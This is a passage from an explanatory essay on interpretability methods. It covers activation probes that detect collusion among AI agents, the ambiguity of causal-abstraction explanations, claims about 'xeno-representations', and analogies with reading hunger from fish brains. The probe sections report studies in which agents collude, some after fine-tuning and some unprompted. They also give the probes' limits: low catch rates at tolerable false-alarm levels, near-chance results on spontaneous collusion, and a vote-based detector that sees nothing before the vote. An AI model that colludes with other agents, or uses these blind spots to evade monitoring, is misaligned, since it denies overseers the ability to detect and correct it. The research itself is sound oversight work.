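A probe that detects an instruction is of little use to someone with a full trace, who can read the instruction. It is more useful when the goal isn't in the context. Mohsin and Rahman tested this case by fine-tuning (further training) some agents on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and others on honest replies. No agent in the new episodes was instructed to collude. The probe trained with refusers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices reached 0.928. So the probes respond to more than the words of an instruction, though they may be detecting a writing style left by the fine-tuning.

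A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. The best version of the free-choice probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for whole groups. When Mohsin and Rahman allowed false alarms in 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of the attempts at collusion. If 10 of 1,010 discussions involved collusion, the probe would raise about ten false alarms and four or five correct ones.

The time of measurement matters as much as the comparison group. A rule based only on votes for the colluders' option, with no activations, had an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion after the vote but detected nothing before it.

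These results may also not apply to agents that begin colluding without being told to. Rose and colleagues found that their probes carried over only partly to such cases. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on one set of them. The agents in that set colluded openly, so simply counting words scored 0.89.

### When several interpretations pass every test

Refusers were useful because an agent can have an instruction without acting on it. Some rival interpretations can't be separated so easily. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for them in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

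- check whether at least one input is 1, and whether both are
- check whether only the first input is 1, and whether only the second is

These procedures have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. To find out which one a network uses, researchers can swap activations between runs. Suppose they think certain neurons represent "at least one input is 1". They run the network on the inputs 0 and 0 but give those neurons the activations they had for 1 and 0. If the explanation is right, the output should change from 0 to 1, because "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false. An explanation's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that it predicts correctly. This approach to matching a simple procedure with a network is called causal abstraction.

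Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate procedures for XOR on the same network. Both correctly predicted the result of every swap, and each did so with several different choices of neurons. They also found many parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and more than one consistent interpretation of a single part. A perfect score on a causal test therefore didn't identify a unique explanation.

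The same difficulty could arise with agent E. Suppose it approves a repair only if the tests pass and the majority approves. It might check the tests and then follow the majority, or start with the majority's view and then confirm it with the tests. Either way, it would give the same answer for all four combinations of test results and majority votes, so replays that change only these inputs can't show which process it uses.

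Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help someone change it. This reply works well for questions about influence, because on both accounts either failing tests or a hostile majority would have changed E's answer, and causal influence requires nothing more. It works less well for predicting what E would do if the test results were missing, since the accounts might then disagree. If they did, an experiment could distinguish between them.

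Méloux and colleagues also consider using stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Larger tasks allow more such tests than XOR, which has only four possible inputs, but they also have many more places to look for an explanation, too many for anyone to search. Researchers test the procedures they think of on a sample of inputs, so a perfect score for one procedure doesn't mean that another would have failed.

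The way researchers translate activations into steps also has to be simple. E's early activations contain the test results and the votes, so a powerful enough program could work out from them that E ought to object, even if E never worked this out itself. Partly for this reason, probes are usually simple weighted sums, although these might miss things that a model stores in a more complicated way.

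### Locating a state without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a state from interpreting it. Researchers have located a state when they can find it repeatedly, measure it, and change the model's behaviour by changing it, and they have interpreted it when they can say what it means. For example, researchers using collusion probes could measure a direction, and erasing it clearly changed behaviour, but the obvious name for it was wrong or at least too specific.

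Pierucci and colleagues also propose that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations and the study of them xeno-interpretability. Their examples are all hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Broken expectation" might describe this feature only roughly.

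They support the proposal with an argument from cardinality, the mathematical theory of the sizes of infinite sets. Any description is a finite string of symbols, so all descriptions fit in one numbered list, with the shortest first. A property of a model's activations can be treated as the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, no numbered list can contain all these sets. For any list, one can define a new property that state 1 has exactly when it lacks property 1, state 2 has exactly when it lacks property 2, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list, so some properties have no description.

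Real computers have finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, so every property has a description in principle, though it may be far too long to use. A single 16-bit activation has 65,536 possible values. If any set of those values counts as a property, it has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ properties, a number with 19,729 digits. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so texts of that length could describe almost none of these properties. This doesn't show that a model has concepts people lack, because the same count applies to a digital thermometer with 65,536 possible readings. Nearly all these properties are arbitrary sets that nothing uses.

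Pierucci and colleagues accept that a property counts as a representation only if the model uses it, and that experiments must show whether any such property lies beyond human concepts. Their argument gives no reason to expect that one does. Every distinction a model uses follows from its weights, and the example model's weights fit into 140 gigabytes. The weights and the rules for running the model together form a finite description of everything it computes. That description may be too long for anyone to understand, but this possibility was already clear without the theory of infinite sets.

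Their point about how researchers search is more persuasive. Probes need labels people have chosen, the Jacobian lens can return only words in the model's vocabulary, and natural language autoencoders write sentences. Sparse autoencoders don't start from labels, but researchers commonly judge them by whether people can name the features. These methods would mostly find familiar concepts even if a model also used unfamiliar ones.

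### Reading hunger or attention from an animal's brain

Biologists would face the same problem if they could record every neuron in a stickleback and wanted to know whether it was hungry. They could feed some fish, leave others unfed and train a probe on the recordings. But the fed fish would also have full stomachs and, judging from the experiments by Nakayama and colleagues, would probably move less. A probe that separated the groups might be detecting stomach fullness or movement instead of hunger. A useful comparison, like the refusers, would be an unfed fish that ignored food because it had just seen a predator.

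Such comparisons are much easier to make with models, because a researcher can delete an instruction from an agent's context but can't change what a fish has already eaten. The researcher can also apply one probe to the activations of all agents that run on the same weights. A probe fitted to one fish may not work on another, because their brains differ.

Attention looks even easier to read, but researchers still need an intervention to show that the information a model drew on affected its answer. Most language models contain a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the test with the rigged tool, researchers could see that the model drew more on its own early answer than on the tool's result. They could similarly compare how much agent E drew on the tests and on the votes. But a token can draw on information that doesn't change the answer,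 just as a fish can look at a neighbour without following it.

Unlike the states that researchers look for in agents, hunger has a physical side that biologists can measure separately, by recording when the fish last ate or how much food is in its stomach. There is no such measure for whether E believed that the tests were sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they change the circumstances in ways that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and check whether the reading changes accordingly. A biologist could similarly check whether a reading of hunger rises with the hours since the last meal. Tiredness might rise with those hours too, so the biologist would also need fish that were tired but well fed.
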